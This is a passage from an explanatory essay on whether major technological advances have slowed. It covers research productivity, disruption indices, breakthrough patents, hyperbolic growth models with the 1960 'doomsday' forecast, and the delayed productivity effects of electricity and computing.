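Gordon is right that some achievements, such as eliminating most infant deaths, can happen only once, but later advances could still matter as much. Someone in 1870 could have correctly said that the railway and the telegraph could happen only once and still have failed to foresee electric light. Crediting later inventions to earlier ones also makes the older period look better. In a review of Gordon's book, the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that commercial air travel can seem less monumental because it built on the internal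 combustion engine. Murphy's treatment of the mobile phone as a mere refinement has the same problem.

By Gordon's own figures, output per hour grew by only 1.5% a year between 1890 and 1920, slightly slower than between 1970 and 2014, even though electricity, cars and aeroplanes were arriving in the earlier period. Slow productivity growth is therefore compatible with a period of great invention, provided that the inventions take a long time to spread. The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly told MIT Technology Review that recent innovations may not have translated into productivity, but that the technologies close to use were "amazingly rich".

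#### Vollrath's rival account

In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Dietrich Vollrath argues that slow growth is mostly a result of success. Growth in output per person fell from about 2.25% a year in the late twentieth century to about 1% in the early twenty-first. He attributes roughly two-thirds of the drop to slower growth in human capital, meaning the amount of labour and skill the population provides. Human capital grew more slowly because people had chosen smaller families, the population was ageing, and education levels were no longer rising as fast.

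Another part of his explanation is the shift from goods to services. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 0.5% in services. If each is half of the economy, overall productivity grows by 1.75%. If goods become so cheap that people spend 80% of their money on services, growth falls to 1%, even though technology is improving as fast as before in both sectors.

Vollrath's account explains living standards better than it explains technology. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) reports that growth in output per person was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2006–16 than in 1970–2006. Fewer hours of work per person, for which ageing is an obvious reason, accounted for 0.62 points of the decline. Slower growth in output per hour accounted for the other 0.78 points.

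The shift to services can't explain all of those 0.78 points either, because productivity also stalled within manufacturing. Gordon and Sayed estimate that factory output per hour grew 4.7% a year in 1996–2004 and 0.1% a year in 2010–16. A shift in spending towards restaurants and healthcare would not have had that effect on factories. Even if Vollrath is right about families and ageing, a slowdown in technology, or in how well firms used it, still needs another explanation.

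### How much progress each researcher produces

Productivity growth could have slowed because fewer people were trying to improve technology. In fact the number of researchers rose enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth of several technologies by the research effort behind them:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers.

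The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by what a highly skilled worker earns, so it doesn't rise just because salaries do. Ideas are hard to count, so Bloom and colleagues define an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage. Under this definition, a constant flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth, and the flow rises only if the growth rate does.

Their clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is growth of about 35% a year, and it stayed remarkably steady for nearly half a century. But by the end of the period it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the effort in the early 1970s counts as 1 unit, research productivity was

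35% / 1 = 35% per unit at the start, and 35% / 18 ≈ 1.9% per unit at the end.

At the later level of research productivity, a team the size of the original would have needed about 36 years, rather than two, to double the number of transistors on a chip.

Other fields show a similar decline. Bloom and colleagues compared growth in the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the amount of research on improving them. They also compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the amount of research on each disease.

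| Field | Change in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% a year | 10 years |
| Crop yields | about −5% a year | 14 years |
| Cancer and heart disease | about −5% a year | 14 years |
| Publicly traded firms, on average | about −10% a year | 7 years |
| US economy since the 1930s | −5.1% a year | 14 years |

The firm data are a check on whether the case studies are typical. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a summary from Stanford University, reports that firms needed, on average, 15 times as many researchers to produce the same growth as 30 years earlier.

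Research productivity across the whole economy is 41 times lower than in the 1930s, because research effort has risen 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity has fallen by a little less than half. This measure includes growth from new technologies as well as old ones. It is therefore meant to account for the possibility that new technologies make up for declines within older ones, as electricity might for steam power or gene editing for chips.

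This is the least precise of Bloom and colleagues' estimates. It counts spending on films, music and books as research, though such spending is not expected to improve factories. It also leaves out research abroad, although American firms use foreign ideas. But they are probably right that reasonable corrections would not reverse a 41-fold decline.

#### Whether percentages are the right measure

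Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that there is no obvious reason to use constant percentage growth as the benchmark for research productivity. Over the 42 or so years that the chip figures cover, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a roughly two-million-fold increase. If output is measured as transistors added per year rather than as percentage growth, each researcher became more than 100,000 times as productive.

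Absolute numbers and percentages are both valid units, but they suit different questions. The absolute number matters when asking how many transistors the industry can make. Percentages are closer to what the objection from missing advances is about, since an extra thousand transistors transformed a chip in 1971 and would make no difference to one today. A change in how people live also has to be large relative to what they already have to count as a major advance, though that is a judgment that can't be settled with data.

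### Why growing effort has not produced acceleration

*Ideas getting harder to find*, an essay on the Progress Forum, points out that falling research productivity doesn't by itself imply stagnation. Growth stays constant as long as the number of researchers rises as fast as each one's yield falls. The yield of chip research halves every ten years, so the industry has had to double its research effort every decade to keep Moore's law going.

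For the growth rate to double every decade, research effort would have to quadruple every decade. After 40 years, the industry would need 256 times as many researchers as at the start, compared with 16 times for steady growth.

On Kurzweil's curve, the pace of progress doubles every decade, so it would have risen 128-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research productivity across the whole economy fell 41-fold over that period, so matching the curve would have taken about 41 × 128, or roughly 5,200, times as many researchers. The actual increase was 23-fold. Even 5,200 is probably too low, since Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity falls faster when a field expands quickly and uses up its easier ideas.

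None of this rules out a later acceleration, which would need either a very large new supply of research effort or a way to stop the yield from falling. Population growth supplied much of the extra effort in the past, and whether it can continue to is a separate question.

#### Chollet's version of the argument

The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion before these data existed. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he accepted that the resources going into science had grown exponentially and that discoveries help scientists make further discoveries, but he argued that progress was still linear because each field gets harder as it matures. He wrote that physicists did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that they may have learned slightly less in that half-century than in the one before.

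He illustrated this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort, and each makes the remaining discoveries that add up to the greatest impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

The figures fall by 61% and then by 21%, not by the same percentage each time, so they don't show the exponential decline that Chollet described. The decline follows almost directly from his assumptions that the pool of discoveries is fixed and that researchers take the best ones first. New fields, however, can refill the pool. Chollet replied that founding new fields gets harder in the same way, but acknowledged that he had no data for this.

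Bloom and colleagues later supplied evidence for the offsetting effect he described, but not for linear progress, since Moore's law and an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year are both exponential. Their results agree with his argument in that exponentially growing effort did not raise the percentage rate of growth.

Chollet applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. He argued that each discovery makes the machine faster but is worth less than the last, so its total knowledge approaches a ceiling and progress dies out unless its computing resources keep growing exponentially. He is in effect assuming that k, the number of further improvements each improvement sets off in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, ends up below 1. An advocate of an intelligence explosion would reject that assumption.

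He also wrote that AI had advanced slowly and linearly since the 1950s. Less than two months later, a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and progress in the field sped up. A model that assumes a fixed number of possible discoveries cannot predict when a new method will make more of them possible.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

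Productivity figures reflect research only indirectly. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure discovery itself in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), using about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, is based on the idea that a disruptive work makes its predecessors obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the older work it drew on.

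For each paper, the index sorts the papers that appear in the next five years into three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The index runs from −1, for work that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for work that completely displaces it. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2.

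Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined, and that of patents fell by at least 78% between 1980 and 2010. They also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of works grew. The objection concerns the number of major advances a year, and a falling average doesn't necessarily mean that number fell, but by their count it wasn't rising either.

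#### The missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the decline to database errors. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later citations to those references, so B and R are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score out of the charts, although they remained in the analysis.

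A few such records can have a large effect on the average. If 5% of papers have a false score of 1 and the rest average 0.02, the overall average is 0.069. If better record-keeping cuts the false scores to 1% of papers, the average falls to 0.030, a drop of more than half with no change in science.

Holst and colleagues checked random samples of the original documents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents with no recorded references did have some. When they removed records with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of references in each record, and the shuffled networks showed nearly the same decline as the real one.

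Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after excluding these records, and that their critics had used a database with far more missing references than the one in the original study. With so many papers, however, even a very small decline can be statistically significant. The reply is therefore better evidence that there was a decline than of how large it was, and it would be unwise to cite the fall of more than 90% as a measurement of how much science has slowed.

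### Counts of breakthroughs

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), the economist Bryan Kelly and three colleagues got a different picture by analyzing the text of American patents. They looked for patents worded differently from earlier ones but similarly to later ones, which suggests that an invention was new and others built on it. They classed the top tenth as breakthroughs. Because this method doesn't need citations, it covers patents as far back as 1840.

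Breakthroughs per person came in waves. Electricity and transport drove a wave that peaked in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity drove another that peaked in the 1920s and 1930s, and computing and communications drove a third that began in the 1980s. This series shows no long decline since 1970. The third wave fits Gordon's description of progress concentrated in information technology, but it conflicts with the idea that inventors have run out of important things to invent.

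Kelly and colleagues found that breakthroughs tended to precede faster productivity growth. The boom of 1994–2004 fits that pattern, but productivity growth then slumped while the number of breakthrough patents was still high. One possible reason is that patent numbers also depend on the law and on company strategy. American firms began patenting much more heavily in the 1980s, partly because courts became friendlier to patent holders, and when there are more patents, more of them tend to meet any fixed test for a breakthrough.

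The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached a much gloomier result in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to roughly its level in 1600.

The main objection to Huebner's rate is that it divides innovations by world population, which grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005. Innovations per head could therefore fall by more than three-quarters without any fall in innovations per year. Most of the added people also lived in countries where few had the education or money to do research. Huebner's rate may be a fair measure of how inventive the average person is, but the progress people experience depends on the total number of inventions.

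Huebner's list also has the same weaknesses as the lists of milestones. The futurist John Smart replied in 2005 that much innovation now happens inside machines and complex systems, where people rarely notice it. That may be true, but it would be hard to test, because anyone can add unnoticed innovations to any period, and the nineteenth century had plenty of unrecorded improvements too.

### Which measures show a slowdown

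| Measure | Trend up to about 2022 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | Slower since 1970, apart from a recovery around 2000 | Includes more than technology and may miss some improvements |
| Research productivity | Falling in nearly every case studied | Depends on treating percentage growth as the benchmark |
| Transistors per chip | Steady exponential growth for nearly half a century | One technology, with ever more researchers |
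| Breakthrough patents per head | Waves, with a high level since the 1980s | Sensitive to how readily firms apply for patents |
| CD index | Probably some decline, of uncertain size | Missing references |
| Huebner's innovations per head | Peak in 1873, then a fall by 2005 to roughly the level of 1600 | Choice of events, and division by world population, which can hide a steady or rising number per year |

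The slowdown in productivity growth is the strongest evidence that major advances were not arriving at a rising rate before generative AI. Productivity covers the whole economy, and the slowdown is large enough to appear whichever data series or starting year is used. Patent data are the best evidence that inventors were still producing important work, but important patents come in waves, so they don't support a smooth acceleration either. Only chips followed a curve like Kurzweil's for decades, while their research workforce grew at a rate that no whole economy could sustain indefinitely.

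## Why the long-run acceleration of growth stopped around 1960

Population growth once supplied much of the extra research effort that kept technology improving, but it has been slowing since the late 1960s. This is the basis of a strong reply to the objection that the yearly major advances have not arrived. People who make this reply argue that economic growth accelerated for thousands of years because a growing population contained ever more inventors, and that it no longer accelerates because this cause stopped working in the middle of the twentieth century. If they are right, the lack of yearly major advances is unsurprising and is weak evidence against a later acceleration with a different cause.

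### The loop between people, ideas and output

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer worked out how such a process could run. He started from the fact that inventing something costs the same however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Better technology raises output. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so extra output mainly supported more children instead of higher incomes. The larger population then produced inventions even faster.

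In the simplest version of his model, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology. Population therefore also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, so a population ten times as large has a growth rate ten times as high.

The economist David Roodman gives a numerical example in an article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he worked. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to raise each input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input by four units, to six, and output to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold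 in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

### The growth equation and its finite date

A single equation describes growth of this kind:

g = s·y^B,

where y is the size of the economy (or population), g is its growth rate, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, as in Kremer's simplest model.

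Any B above 0 produces infinite output at a finite date. Since g is the change in y divided by y, the equation is the same as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B).

The easiest way to solve it is to follow y^(−B), which shrinks to zero as y goes to infinity. Its rate of change is

−B·y^(−B−1) × s·y^(1+B) = −B·s,

which is constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value, y₀^(−B), and reaches zero after

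T = y₀^(−B) / (B·s) = 1 / (B·g₀),

where g₀ = s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 from 12,000 years of world output. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If growth starts at 2% a year, output would become infinite in 1/(0.55 × 0.02), or about 91 years.

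| Size of economy | Growth rate (% a year) | Years since start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 49 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 62 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 71 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 89 |
| infinite | infinite | 91 |

At a constant 2%, the same economy would grow only about sixfold in 91 years.

### Infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this type is the 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their formula was

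population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. This corresponds to a B of almost exactly 1. The end date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, but 2026.87 falls on about 13 November, which was a Friday. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the University of Illinois alumni association that calls the formula tongue-in-cheek.

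The three were electrical engineers, and their paper had no model of invention. They noted that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and so form coalitions against nature, which they argued might make a larger population grow faster. They concluded that humanity's great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve, and called for cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

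Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If they were right, the predicted date was more stable than we would expect from Kelly's argument about milestone charts. But none of these rulers had figures for world population, and the modern estimates for their times are partly guesswork.

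When the predicted date arrived, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The table compares the formula with the population figures that Kremer collected.

| Year | Population by formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth by formula over next decade (% a year) | Actual growth over next decade (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
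| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | – | – |

Around 1980, the population growth rate fell below the formula's prediction, but the population itself did not until the 1990s. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell behind around 1993. Someone checking only population would have thought the forecast was doing well for about 25 years after the growth rate peaked.

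Kremer extended the test back to one million BC and found that annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. If that relationship still held, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by more than 4% a year, but it is growing by about 1%.

### Roodman's forecast of 2047

Population is now a poor measure of the world's capacity to invent, because people are much richer than they used to be. Roodman therefore modelled total world output. His series begins in 10,000 BC with $1.6 billion a year, or 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends in 2019 with about $74 trillion.

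He also added random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one reached infinite output before 3000 BC, while others had not reached it by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. The probability of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69.

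Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. The probability is so extreme because the model allows for bad luck but not for a change in the growth process itself. When he fitted the model only to data before a given year and used it to predict output in that year, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. The last four data points, all since 1990, were unusually low compared with the simulations. As he acknowledges, the model does not capture either the speed of industrialisation or the slower, steadier growth of recent decades.

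The forecast depends on faster growth than the world has had. Under the simple formula, with B at 0.55, output would become infinite 28 years after 2019 only if growth in 2019 were already 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. World output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.6% a year. Starting from that rate, the wait would be about 50 years, to roughly 2069, if growth started accelerating again immediately.

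A reader commenting on AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from around 6% to 3.5%. If the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power B, and B is 0.55, an economy eight times larger should have been growing about three times as fast, at nearly 19%. The reader suspected that the highest growth rates in history are already in the past. A forecaster who disagrees needs to explain why growth slowed after the 1960s.

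### How prosperity broke the loop

The most likely explanation is that extra output stopped leading to extra people. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to the Open Philanthropy article. The average woman had almost five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites a United Nations projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

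In Kremer's fuller model, the loop would end this way because population can only grow so fast. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. In poor societies, higher incomes mean more surviving children. In rich ones, parents' time is worth more and education matters more, so people have smaller families. Population growth then slows because of prosperity, not famine or overcrowding. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut proposed in the 1960 paper.

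In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander plotted how long world output took to double against the number of years before 2020. For thousands of years, doubling times shortened along a nearly straight line that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped shortening around 1960.

Alexander's choice of 2020 as the reference year affects how sharp the break looks, because a later year would squeeze the most recent points together. But he says a similar pattern appears when the size of the economy replaces the date, which needs no reference year.

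He argues that industrial societies used their extra output to build machines instead of supporting more people. A tractor can replace farm workers, but it can't invent anything. Greater wealth therefore no longer increased the number of inventors as reliably as it had when more food meant more people.

#### Why fewer births are not the whole explanation

World population has more than doubled since 1968. If technology grew at a rate proportional to the number of people, as in Kremer's simplest model, it would now be improving more than twice as fast as it was then. It isn't, so the end of the feedback loop between population and technology can't explain the slowdown unless ideas have also become harder to find.

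Kremer considers a version, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, in which they do. In the long run,

growth of technology = ψ·n / (1 − φ),

where n is population growth, ψ measures how research output responds to the number of people, and φ measures how existing technology affects further research. A φ below 1 means that a constant number of people can't sustain constant percentage growth. With Kremer's illustrative values of ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, technology grows twice as fast as population. Population growth of 1% a year supports 2% growth in technology, 0.5% supports 1%, and zero eventually supports none.

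The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would probably not have stopped the acceleration by itself either. In Roodman's theoretical model, output feeds back into every input, including people, and growth can explode even while research yields fall. A steady level of output is stable in his main example only if the parameter for how much harder each advance makes the next is at least three times the value he derives from Bloom and colleagues' data. On this account, growth stopped accelerating because research got harder while population growth slowed.

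Slowing population growth is a good explanation of why world growth stopped accelerating, but a poor one of why American productivity growth slowed when it did. That slowdown began around 1970, and a fall in births after 1968 could not have reduced the number of working scientists until about 1990. Roodman also notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at an average of 1.7% a year. Americans could use ideas from abroad, and a rising share of the population went into research. A rising share can make up for slower population growth until most people who could be researchers already are.

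### Whether growth was accelerating before industry

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the evidence fits the view that growth accelerated only during the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits an acceleration since ancient times. If that view is right, there was no ancient trend to break in 1960. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

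The other long data series are not independent checks. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of research notes for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, compares the two main estimates of world output. One takes its ancient population figures from Kremer, and the other relies heavily on the 1978 population atlas that Kremer also used for the years before 1500.

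Small errors in these figures matter a lot. In Kremer's table, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Suppose the AD 1 figure is too low by a factor of 1.5.

| Period | Growth with 170 million in AD 1 (% a year) | Growth with 255 million in AD 1 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 0.061 | 0.034 |

Growth sped up by about 60% after AD 1 if we use Kremer's figure, but slowed down if we use the higher one. Christiano, who disagreed with most of Garfinkel's conclusions, accepted that an error of this size was plausible.

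Garfinkel prefers to treat industrialisation as a one-off transition. Before it, economies ran on muscle, wood and wind, few people could read, and organised research barely existed. All of this changed within a few centuries. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. In this account, growth jumped because of several connected changes, and population size was not the main cause.

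Christiano objected that a model with a separate growth rate for each era has more parameters, so it should fit the past better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would produce much the same pattern.

#### Roodman's reply about B

Roodman's main criticism was that Garfinkel had largely tested the wrong claim. In much of the paper, Garfinkel tests whether growth was proportional to size, which means a B of 1. Roodman argued in a comment under the paper that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value makes output reach infinity at a finite date. At a starting growth rate of 2%, that takes 50 years if B is 1, 91 years if it is 0.55 and 500 years if it is 0.1.

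Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question and that his paper had mixed the two. But the reply supports the general theory of a singularity more than a forecast of one this century, because a B of 0.1 would put the date in the 2500s. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population before 1700, the range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are too weak to rule out either exponential growth or something close to Roodman's estimate.

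#### Kremer's isolated regions

Kremer also proposes a test that does not depend on ancient population totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another for about 10,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have been more advanced when contact resumed around 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
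|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the expected order. The Americas had cities and calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmania had neither boomerangs nor polished stone tools. On Flinders Island, a far smaller island near Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by luck.

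This is good evidence that the size of a connected population matters, although larger regions also tend to have more plants and animals to domesticate. It is weaker evidence for a particular growth curve, because when Kremer set his model to match the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the population density he reports for the Americas.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for the loop. That seems fair, since the link from people to ideas is plausible and has some independent support, and fertility has undoubtedly fallen. The claim that growth followed one smooth hyperbola for 10,000 years is much less certain, so the argument that the singularity was on schedule until 1960 is weaker than Alexander's chart suggests.

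### What each side expects if machines could do research

Alexander thinks AI could restore the feedback loop that ended around 1960 by letting money buy researchers again. Higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. The AI systems would not need to be much smarter than people, as long as the computing power available for research grew along with the economy. He expects hyperbolic growth to resume in that case, until some other bottleneck stops it.

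In the Open Philanthropy article, Roodman calls AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, though not an infinite one. He also takes the equations as a warning of instability in general. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

Garfinkel thinks history gives less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbolic models suggest, but he doesn't expect the current growth rate to last forever. The growth rate has already jumped twice, with farming and with industry, and he thinks this record alone makes at least one more jump more likely than not. Machine researchers could cause such a jump, as in Hanson's theory of growth modes. Growth might then settle at a new steady rate, whereas a restored feedback loop would keep accelerating it.

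Nobody can use these equations to predict when machines will be able to do research. The 2047 date depends on output still producing more inventors, as it did before the 1960s. If machines restored that link, forecasters would have to start counting from then. At 3% growth and a B of 0.55, the formula would give about 61 years, but B for machines could be very different from B for people.

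## Delays, obstacles and poor measurement

Slower population growth could explain a real lack of major advances. Other possible explanations assume that the advances have been invented but their results don't yet show. Businesses may need decades to learn how to use a new technology, high costs or laws may keep it out of use, or economists may fail to count its benefits. None of these explanations depends on people getting used to change, since they would apply even to someone watching closely for it.

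### Solow's paradox

The economist Robert Solow (1987) gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book about American manufacturing: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In the sentence before it, which Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, he said that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

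One explanation is that computers still made up only a small share of output and of the capital stock. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists this first among the common explanations. If computers earn 1% of national income and firms enlarge their stock of them by 20% a year, computers add 1% of 20%, or 0.2 percentage points, to annual growth. That contribution is easy to miss because growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

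Solow later changed his mind. A reader's comment under Yoram's *Solow's computer age quote* quotes Solow telling the New York Times in March 2000 that computers were now visible in the productivity statistics.

### How factories learned to use electricity

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow by pointing to the slow adoption of electricity. Thomas Edison opened the first commercial central power station in New York in 1882 (U.S. Census Bureau, *History and the Census*). Electricity still lit only 3% of American homes in 1899, according to David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and factories took about two more decades to get half of their mechanical power from it. The shares below come from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

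| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

The delay came mostly from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor, and leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. Machines therefore stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

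The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s, some put a smaller motor on each group of machines, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But by Devine's figures, fuel was about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

The large gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, run cranes overhead and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from factories whose output had risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

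Most manufacturers waited anyway, because their old factories still worked and tearing them down did not pay. Separate motors for a group of machines needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving the whole group, and power from utilities did not become much cheaper until after 1914. Some manufacturers never made the change. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

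David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. In Devine's data, factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work.

David and Wright also attribute the surge to the end of mass immigration, which left industrial wages 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before and gave employers a reason to use workers better. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) estimate that electrical equipment, including its side effects on other parts of the factory, accounted for only 28% of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s. So the delay was real, but most of the surge that followed had other causes, and it would be risky to assume that every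 delayed technology will eventually produce a similar one.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes that learning to use a new technology can even make productivity appear to fall. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work. This is an investment, since it pays off for years, but national accountants mostly don't record it as one, so the firm's workers and machines appear to produce less than before.

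Suppose a firm uses inputs worth 100 a year to produce goods worth 100. For two years it diverts a tenth of its effort to training and reorganisation. From the third year it returns all its effort to production and makes goods worth 115 a year. Suppose also that the know-how it built up provides a service worth 3 a year, as a machine of the same value would.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
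|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Know-how created (unrecorded) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Service from know-how (unrecorded) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Recorded productivity | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 112 |

In the model, recorded productivity falls by 10% even though nothing has got worse, then rises by 28% when the true gain is 12%. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape. It disappears once the firm's investment in know-how reaches a steady rate, so the model can't explain low productivity that lasts indefinitely.

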